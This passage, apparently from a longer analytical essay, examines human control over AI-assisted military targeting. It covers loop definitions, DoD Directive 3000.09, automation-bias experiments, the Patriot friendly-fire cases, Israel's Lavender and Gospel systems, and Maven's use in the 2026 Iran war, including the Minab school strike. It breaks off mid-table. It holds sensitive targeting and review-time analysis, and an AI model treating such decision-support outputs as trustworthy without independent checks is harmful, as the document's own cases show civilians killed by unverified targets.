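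The attack cost Ukraine far less than the damage cost Russia, even if the preparation cost far more than the drones. Ukraine needed only a small force because Russia had prepared its bases for attacks from far away, not for drones launched nearby. This success doesn't mean Ukraine could repeat the attack, because Russia can search lorries near its bases, put aircraft under nets or in shelters, and move them more often. These measures cost money but don't require a better interceptor.

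The main lesson of the strike is about first-strike advantage. The bombers were valuable, parked in the open and unable to move in time, so an attacker could gain a great deal by striking without warning. Some of the bombers can also carry nuclear weapons. Any nuclear power that parks its bombers this way gives an opponent a reason to attack early in a crisis, and has a reason to get them into the air as soon as it suspects an attack.

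## What human control of a strike means

When Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers, people chose the targets, and software may have flown some of the drones over the last stretch. Soldiers and officials usually describe such arrangements by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. Each attack needs the approval of a person in the loop, while a person on the loop can only stop it and a person out of the loop can do neither.

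These labels describe a weapon's configuration. They are a poor guide to who decides what it hits, because they cover only the last moment before an attack.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 100 targets and an officer has to approve each one. Checking a target takes three minutes: 30 seconds to watch the video, a minute to compare it with a second source, 30 seconds to look at the no-strike list and a minute to think about who might be nearby. The whole list would take five hours. If the commander wants it back in half an hour, the officer has 18 seconds per target. The officer is still in the loop, since each strike needs their approval, but the software has chosen most of the targets. This is one of the main objections to the AI-generated target lists that Israel has used in Gaza.

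An approval given in seconds can also be sound, because its soundness depends on how much the officer knew when the request arrived. An officer who has watched the same truck for an hour and seen soldiers load it with shells can approve the strike in a second on the basis of what they have already seen.

A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy searches for the transmissions of air-defence radars. After launch, no person picks the individual radar, so the human is out of the loop. But if the area is a strip of desert containing only military radars, and the flight lasts 20 minutes, the person who launched the weapon has still made almost all the important decisions.

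Suppose that a similar weapon searches 400 square kilometres of farmland with a camera for two hours. The area contains three missile launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries, and the classifier mistakes 0.1% of lorries for launchers, or two on average. If the weapon is equally likely to come across any of these five vehicles first, there is a 40% chance that it will dive at a lorry. The person's knowledge of the area also goes out of date, since refugees could arrive an hour after the release. The person's control therefore depends on the limits they set on the area, the duration and the type of target.

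The third case is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself, and a sailor can stop it, so the human is on the loop. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in about seven seconds, hardly enough time to notice a mistake. In effect, the captain made the decision to fire earlier, by ordering automatic mode. In February 1991, after Iraq fired a missile towards the battleship USS *Missouri*, the ship released chaff, a cloud of strips that reflect radar. A nearby frigate's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

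So a person who releases a weapon over empty desert and is then out of the loop may have more control than an officer in the loop who has 18 seconds to decide.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard for what the loop labels leave out. The phrase caught on, but states have never agreed on what it means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven suggested two conditions for it. First, the weapon's behaviour must respond to the reasons people have for attacking or holding back. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. The weapon over the farmland fails the first condition if it cannot detect refugees, because their arrival would have made its operator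 hold back. An officer who has never learned how the target list was compiled may fail the second.

The United States uses a different standard. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its attacks. American diplomats have argued that the right level varies from weapon to weapon, and that people can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon by hand, for example by deciding beforehand where and when to release it.

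Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The criticism is fair, since a rule is hard to break when its requirements change with the circumstances. But "meaningful" has the same defect, and "appropriate" suits the Phalanx better, because the weapon would be useless if a sailor had to approve every burst.

The directive's definitions are more useful than either phrase. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, so a weapon sent against it is semi-autonomous. A weapon sent against any T-72 in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

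| Example | Category in the directive | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Loitering weapon that attacks any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Separate software that ranks targets for an officer | Apparently not a weapon system | No |

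Where the extra approval applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. They check, among other things, that it will complete its attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or ask the operator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often claim it does. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through one.

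According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group, but no major new limits. It also dropped the Department of Defense's 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not choose new targets after losing communications. Dropping this rule has limited effect, because a drone that can choose new targets is an autonomous weapon and still needs the senior officials' approval.

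The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force.

Analysts disagree about what the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, would go further and treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and send other weapons against them without an operator. This seems right, since it makes little difference to the people under attack whether the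 software that selects them runs on the drone or on a server. But this definition would still exclude the software used by the officer with 18 seconds per target, because a person approves each attack.

### What a person needs in order to decide

To control a strike, a person needs time, as the first case shows. They also need information from outside the software, an understanding of how the software fails, and the authority to refuse.

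An officer checking a classifier's targets needs independent information, because an officer who looks at the same picture will make nearly the same errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and that four officers deal with the list in different ways.

| What the officer does | Wrong targets refused (of 100) | Correct targets refused (of 900) | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
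|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Refuses 5% at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Studies the same picture as the software | 20 | 45 | 9% |
| Checks a second source | 70 | 45 | 3% |

The test of an officer's review is whether the officer refuses wrong targets more often than correct ones. The second officer's 50 refusals achieve nothing, though they might look conscientious in a report. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the proposals may be correct.

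Having several sources does not help much if they all mislead in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former American Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near may be quicker to see enemies, so the three reports were perhaps less independent than they seemed.

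Understanding the system means knowing when not to rely on it. An operator should know, for instance, that the developers trained a detector only on summer footage, with no snow. The directive requires training, as well as displays that operators can readily understand. These requirements are easier to meet for a gun with three modes than for a neural network, whose developers often can't explain an individual error.

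Officers' authority to refuse a strike depends partly on their incentives. They will refuse less often if they have to justify each refusal in writing but can approve with a click, or if their commander judges them by the number of strikes. They may also get all the blame if a target they wrongly refused later kills somebody, but can blame the software if they wrongly approve one.

An army could measure some of this. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. A headquarters could likewise insert known wrong targets into its lists during exercises and count how many the officers reject.

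### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation argue first that the machine has to choose the target because the opponent will jam the link to the operator. Bondar and Mande call this link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, since most of them are useless once they lose it. The opponent will jam the link, but terminal guidance and optical fibres often let a pilot pick the target anyway. The argument is better for weapons that search far behind the front, beyond any reliable link, for targets nobody has located in advance, because the only alternative to letting the weapon select a target is not to attack.

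The second argument is that attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. This is true for a ship under missile attack. It applies much less to an attack on a building or a parked vehicle, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Even in the hurried attempt to kill Saddam Hussein in 2003, most of the hour passed before the bomber turned towards its target, so another minute of checking would have added little to the total time. Some targets do disappear within a minute, and a commander who waits may lose the chance to strike them. But the commander can decide to accept that loss, while a ship's captain facing a missile can't choose to wait.

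Bondar and Mande report that one small drone strike typically takes three to six people, and they think human operators won't be able to process all the data that future unmanned forces produce. Software can sort that data without having permission to attack. Having one pilot supervise ten drones would require far fewer people, but if the pilot looks at each drone for 20 seconds in turn, each one goes unwatched for three minutes at a time, and a pilot who is nominally on the loop will miss most of what happens.

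The third argument is that opponents will delegate attacks to machines regardless of what anyone else does. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them, but they also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Even if the stronger claim is correct, an opponent's use of a weapon doesn't show that the weapon is good. If investigators are right about the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, its software missed the likely target and the drone killed three civilians. Still, a state that refuses all experiments could fall years behind if machine target selection turns out to win battles. Bondar and Mande propose gaining experience in training exercises, which would address that worry without requiring anyone to delegate attacks in war.

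### The case against delegation

Ramos argues against delegating the decision to strike because it depends on context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which by drawing on what they know about people and the place. He argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns to produce a probability, and that more data will not give it judgment. He limits this claim to close combat on the ground, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

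Ramos's own story is an objection to his argument, because an experienced officer using human judgment and several sources made the wrong decision. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. For someone deciding whether to trust people or software, the important question is which makes fewer and less serious mistakes, whether or not the software understands anything. Nobody has published a fair comparison in close combat, so his claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace people there goes further than the evidence. The burden of proof should still be on those who want to delegate, because a classifier's test results are weak evidence of how it will perform in places, or against tricks, that were absent from its training data.

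The second argument is legal. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan, and may vanish if the enemy retreats. A weapon without information about the plan can't make this comparison. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander can make it before releasing the weapon, and that no general rule of law requires a person to approve every shot. That reply is convincing for a short flight over a small area, but less so for a longer one, because the situation has more time to change.

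The third argument is about accountability. After his mistake, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. If a loitering weapon hits a school bus, the programmer did not intend it, the manufacturer met the specification, and the officer who released the weapon did not know the bus was there. The usual answer is that the officer is responsible, as with artillery. The White House takes the same view in NSPM-11, which keeps commanders at every level responsible for the lawful use of AI. But assigning responsibility on paper does not help the officer prevent the next accident. Punishing someone for an error they could neither foresee nor stop is unfair and leaves the software unchanged.

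These arguments count mostly against weapons that search wide areas for a long time among civilians. The case for delegation is strongest when the weapon defends a ship or base against missiles. Many cases fall in between, such as a short search for tanks in a valley that civilians have probably left. Whether delegation is justified in those cases depends on error rates that no army has published.

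### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Keeping a person in the loop makes sense only if that person sometimes catches errors. Automation bias, which leads people to trust a machine too much, interferes with this. So does algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of both mistrust and overtrust in earlier research, and called for studies under operational conditions and stress.

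Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in pictures. They then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, depending on their group, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how reliable they said the adviser was, and asked participants how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it.

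People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. People's answers were also affected by the difficulty of the picture, their confidence in themselves and how the AI was described.

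If soldiers react the same way, a short introductory course could make matters worse by turning their suspicion into unjustified trust. But the participants were members of the public at home, who faced no consequences for being wrong and had no training in recognising aircraft.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants images of the civilian victims of drone strikes. Participants then had to decide quickly whether briefly displayed targets were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with each decision at random, and participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. Roughly 70% of their first answers were correct, but only about half of their final ones were. The pictures were deliberately ambiguous and the participants were mostly students and online volunteers,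 so the figures would probably be different for trained crews. The result still shows that a person in the loop can make the outcome worse.

Research with military participants has mostly measured attitudes. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers at two war colleges and found that they trusted AI-enabled systems more when these were precise, non-lethal and under human oversight. But officers who prefer human oversight may still accept a wrong recommendation when they are tired. An experiment that gave experienced targeting staff a realistic mixture of correct and wrong proposals, under time pressure, would be far more informative. Armed forces may have run such experiments in secret.

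### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known evidence about trained crews comes from the invasion of Iraq, where an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, killing both airmen. The system's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted that description. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply. The crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They made the decision themselves, but almost all their information came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

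Ten days later another battery destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the first accident, crews kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a further order. When a false missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in auto-fire mode and launched at once. The officer had the time and authority to hold fire but misunderstood what the order would do in that mode.

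In 2005 an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that friendly flights may have outnumbered hostile ones by about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce four false alarms for each real missile. Telling objects apart is certainly easier in the sky than in a ruined street, but the Patriot cases don't fit Ramos's description of the task as straightforward. The crews had a rare target among thousands of harmless ones, and both times the software was wrong about what it had detected.

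People can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, thought it was diving towards them. An automatic system might have done better that day but worse in 2003. A sensible design would compare the person's judgement with the software's and require more checks when they disagree, if there is time.

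### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon has decided to adopt AI faster. In a January 2026 memo quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (2026), it promised to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". The strategy also called for contracts that would let the armed forces use commercial AI for any lawful purpose.

This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, though it did not object to such weapons in principle. The Pentagon replied that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. In late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies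 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then went to court.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had a point. An armed force can't depend on a supplier that may switch off a system during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But the Pentagon's standard is its own directive, which it can rewrite or waive. Anthropic's doubt about reliability was a technical judgement, and a legal right to use the model doesn't show that the model is reliable.

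NSPM-11 settled the policy but not the technical question. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the lawyers Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) interpret this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

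On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he argued that war was changing faster than the process to support it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants a first operating capability by 1 October 2027.

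The command is still a plan, and its legal basis is unsettled. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it and notify Congress within 60 days, but its special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation. A rival Senate proposal would give authority over operational testing to a similar command. That could shorten delays, but a commander tasked with fielding drones quickly would also oversee the tests that might hold them back.

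Funding for autonomous forces is growing faster than legislation is advancing. Bondar and Mande report that the group on which the Pentagon had planned to build these forces began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much.

Oversight has not grown with it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports the review's findings that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February and that 29 of the 64 measures in the department's own plan were incomplete in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

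The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, which included software for identifying targets automatically. Six had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reports, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime to be in place before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service. The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because not all ten projects are weapons and some were at an early stage. The ten are also a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

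ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to fill the staffing gaps and to give the council a charter. But officials had earlier told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. The division with the vacancies also helps to teach the rest of the department about responsible AI. If Horowitz and Kahn's results apply to soldiers, rapid adoption with little training is the combination most likely to produce automation bias.

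### British policy

Britain's stated position is closer to meaningful human control. In a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate", and the two countries might well approve the same ship's gun and loitering weapon. But Britain has made a political promise about a class of weapons that the United States has set up a procedure for approving.

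Britain also wants to strike faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, AI and weapons across the armed forces so that whichever unit is best placed can attack. The web is mainly decision support, so the promise about autonomous weapons barely applies to it. People could approve every attack without having enough time to judge any of them.

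In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in these plans and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without a count of the civilians its strikes kill, the ministry cannot work out how often its officers approve a wrong target, or whether they do better or worse once software suggests targets.

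## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Most of the public evidence about AI-generated target lists comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The software in both wars was decision support, so officers had to approve the strikes. Critics say these officers often had too little time or information to judge what they were approving. Neither the Israeli nor the US military has published its records, so outsiders rely mainly on anonymous officers and officials.

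### How software proposes a target

The process begins with collecting data. According to Israeli officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Israel's campaign to kill Iran's leaders relied on recruited insiders and on hacked street cameras, payment platforms and internet hubs.

Fusion then links records about the same person or place. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to somebody who lives there. But if a man gives his phone to a cousin, the software may add the cousin's movements to the man's file.

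A classifier scores people or buildings much as it scores images, except that it weighs facts, such as how often a phone has called known militants, instead of pixels. A person or building that scores above the threshold becomes a candidate target.

The software then ranks the candidates. In a simple version, commanders give each type of target a value, and the software multiplies that value by the candidate's score. A headquarters worth 10 points with a score of 0.6 gets 6, and a missile launcher worth 6 points with a score of 0.9 gets 5.4, so the headquarters ranks first. The software then suggests a weapon that is in range and powerful enough, and may estimate how many civilians are nearby. A person approves, changes or refuses the proposal.

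A mistake at the start can pass through all these steps. If a database lists a clinic as a headquarters, the software may rank the building correctly by the commander's priorities, choose a suitable weapon and give the building's exact coordinates, leading to an accurate strike on a clinic.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not watch all the video from American drones. Its first software detected and labelled objects such as vehicles and people. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018.

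Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which covers far more of the kill chain. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Military Times article republished by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, these were the first specific strikes for which the American military publicly said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets.

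Bloomberg reported that month that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. A targeting officer in the corps said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

Language models extend this automation to text. They learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of writing, and can summarise reports, translate intercepted messages and answer questions about documents. An analyst could ask which naval sites appear in reports from the past month instead of reading them all. During the Iran war, the Maven Smart System included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's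 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ over when a point of interest becomes a target, but the Decoder's figure counts suggestions, so it doesn't show that Claude chose what American forces hit.

Language models can also produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators asked for an investigation into an operation that the military called off after allegedly false AI-generated information entered an intelligence report. The senators relied on press reports and published no independent evidence.

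### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used different systems to propose buildings and people as targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting in May 2021, and that Israel had attacked half of them. Before that, he said, the military had produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In early November 2023, the military said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets since the start of the new war, or about 440 a day.

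The Lavender system rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Changing phones often or belonging to a chat group with a known militant could raise a person's rating. One source said the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data, which would lead the software to treat similar people as militants.

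According to Abraham's sources, officers checked several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. Commanders then allowed them to use its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. Other software alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

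If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. If that rate came from a sample of, say, 300 names, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,500 to 5,000. These figures rely on the army's own view of who counts as a militant, and not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said it used no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

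The military's denial that it uses predictive software is hard to reconcile with a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that started from known Hamas members, looked for people with similar features, and ranked them. He added that people made the decisions. The military's claim about independent examination is harder to test, because the military described its rules, while Abraham's sources described what they did. The accounts of six insiders are good evidence that some officers approved targets hastily, but the 20-second figure comes from one officer, and nobody outside the military has checked the sample.

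### The pace of the war on Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strikes, Particle News reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, draws partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said that in earlier conflicts staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets,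 which included judging how each one served the aims of the operation. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died.

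The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which was high on Central Command's list of targets. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. In satellite images, The New York Times found three new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

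The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless passed the building to Central Command labelled as a military target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

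Central Command's staff also used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That would date the imagery to about 2019, but commercial pictures already showed the sports field in 2018. The military's pictures may have been older than reported or less sharp, or an analyst may have failed to recognise what they showed.

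Staff missed several chances to correct the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts. The team did not review the site, partly because the planners had decided not to involve them.

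### What Maven had to do with it

Officials gave different accounts of AI's role during the inquiry. In March, they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

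The accounts are compatible if people created the false record and then failed to catch it because they trusted Maven to do a check that it did not do. Staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were current, which would be a less common form of automation bias.

Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike the company added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. Such a warning was therefore technically possible, though it is unclear whether it would have worked at Minab. If all the data available to Maven described the building as a naval facility, the new functions would have found no inconsistency. Software could still have flagged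 the age of the imagery or compared the coordinates with a public map.

Nobody has shown publicly that Maven raised the school's priority, or that Claude handled any information about it. Staff entered the site into Maven as a target, and it later appeared among those recommended for the first day, but it is unclear how much the software influenced that choice. Staff working by hand from the same database might well have made the same mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. It was the only target the CIA nominated in that war, so the error did not come from handling a long list of targets.

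UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school was a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

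### How much time there is to check

The strike was one reason for a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that can hold hearings but cannot write laws, hosted the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

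Simple arithmetic can test the warning that targeting is too fast for people to check:

time per target = number of reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

Neither Israel nor the United States has said how many people reviewed targets. In the table, the numbers of targets and the size of the American team come from officials or the press, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Case | Reported figures | Assumptions | Time per target |
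|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel, May 2021 | 100 new targets a day | 10 reviewers, 8 hours a day | 48 minutes |
| Gaza, October–November 2023 | 12,000 targets in 27 days | 10 reviewers, 12 hours a day | 16 minutes |
| Iran, first day, civilian-harm team after the cuts | 1,000 targets, 1 person | Two 12-hour days before the attack | 86 seconds |
| The same team before the cuts | 1,000 targets, 10 people | Two 12-hour days before the attack | 14 minutes |

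The Iranian cases are hypothetical because the planners did not involve the team. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders also took part in the review, and staff had developed some of the targets years earlier. But the table shows that one person could not have done the team's former job.

The formula also gives the number of reviewers an army needs. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to get a recent picture of a site, compare it with the old one and look the place up on a public map. A thousand targets then take 333 hours, which 14 analysts could manage in two 12-hour days. The New York Times reports that the two American agencies that handle target and imagery intelligence have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Analysts could therefore probably have rechecked all of the first day's targets, even shortly before the attack. Newser reports that American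 procedures call for a recheck in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

The same arithmetic makes Lavender look worse. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, ten officers working 12-hour days would need more than three months. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks had to find many more reviewers or accept very short reviews.

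However, the time spent on each target does not show what reviewers looked at. Two minutes on the school's website might have been enough, while an hour with a seven-year-old photograph would have been of little use.

### More time for judgment or more strikes

Supporters of decision-support software argue that it does the tedious work and leaves people more time to think. Critics reply that commanders use the saved time to order more strikes. Both can be right, depending on how many targets the commander wants.

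Suppose a staff has 400 working hours before an attack. Without software, each target takes three and a half hours to prepare and half an hour to judge, so the staff can handle 100 targets. Software then cuts the preparation to five minutes.

| Targets the commander wants | Time left to judge each one |
|---|---|
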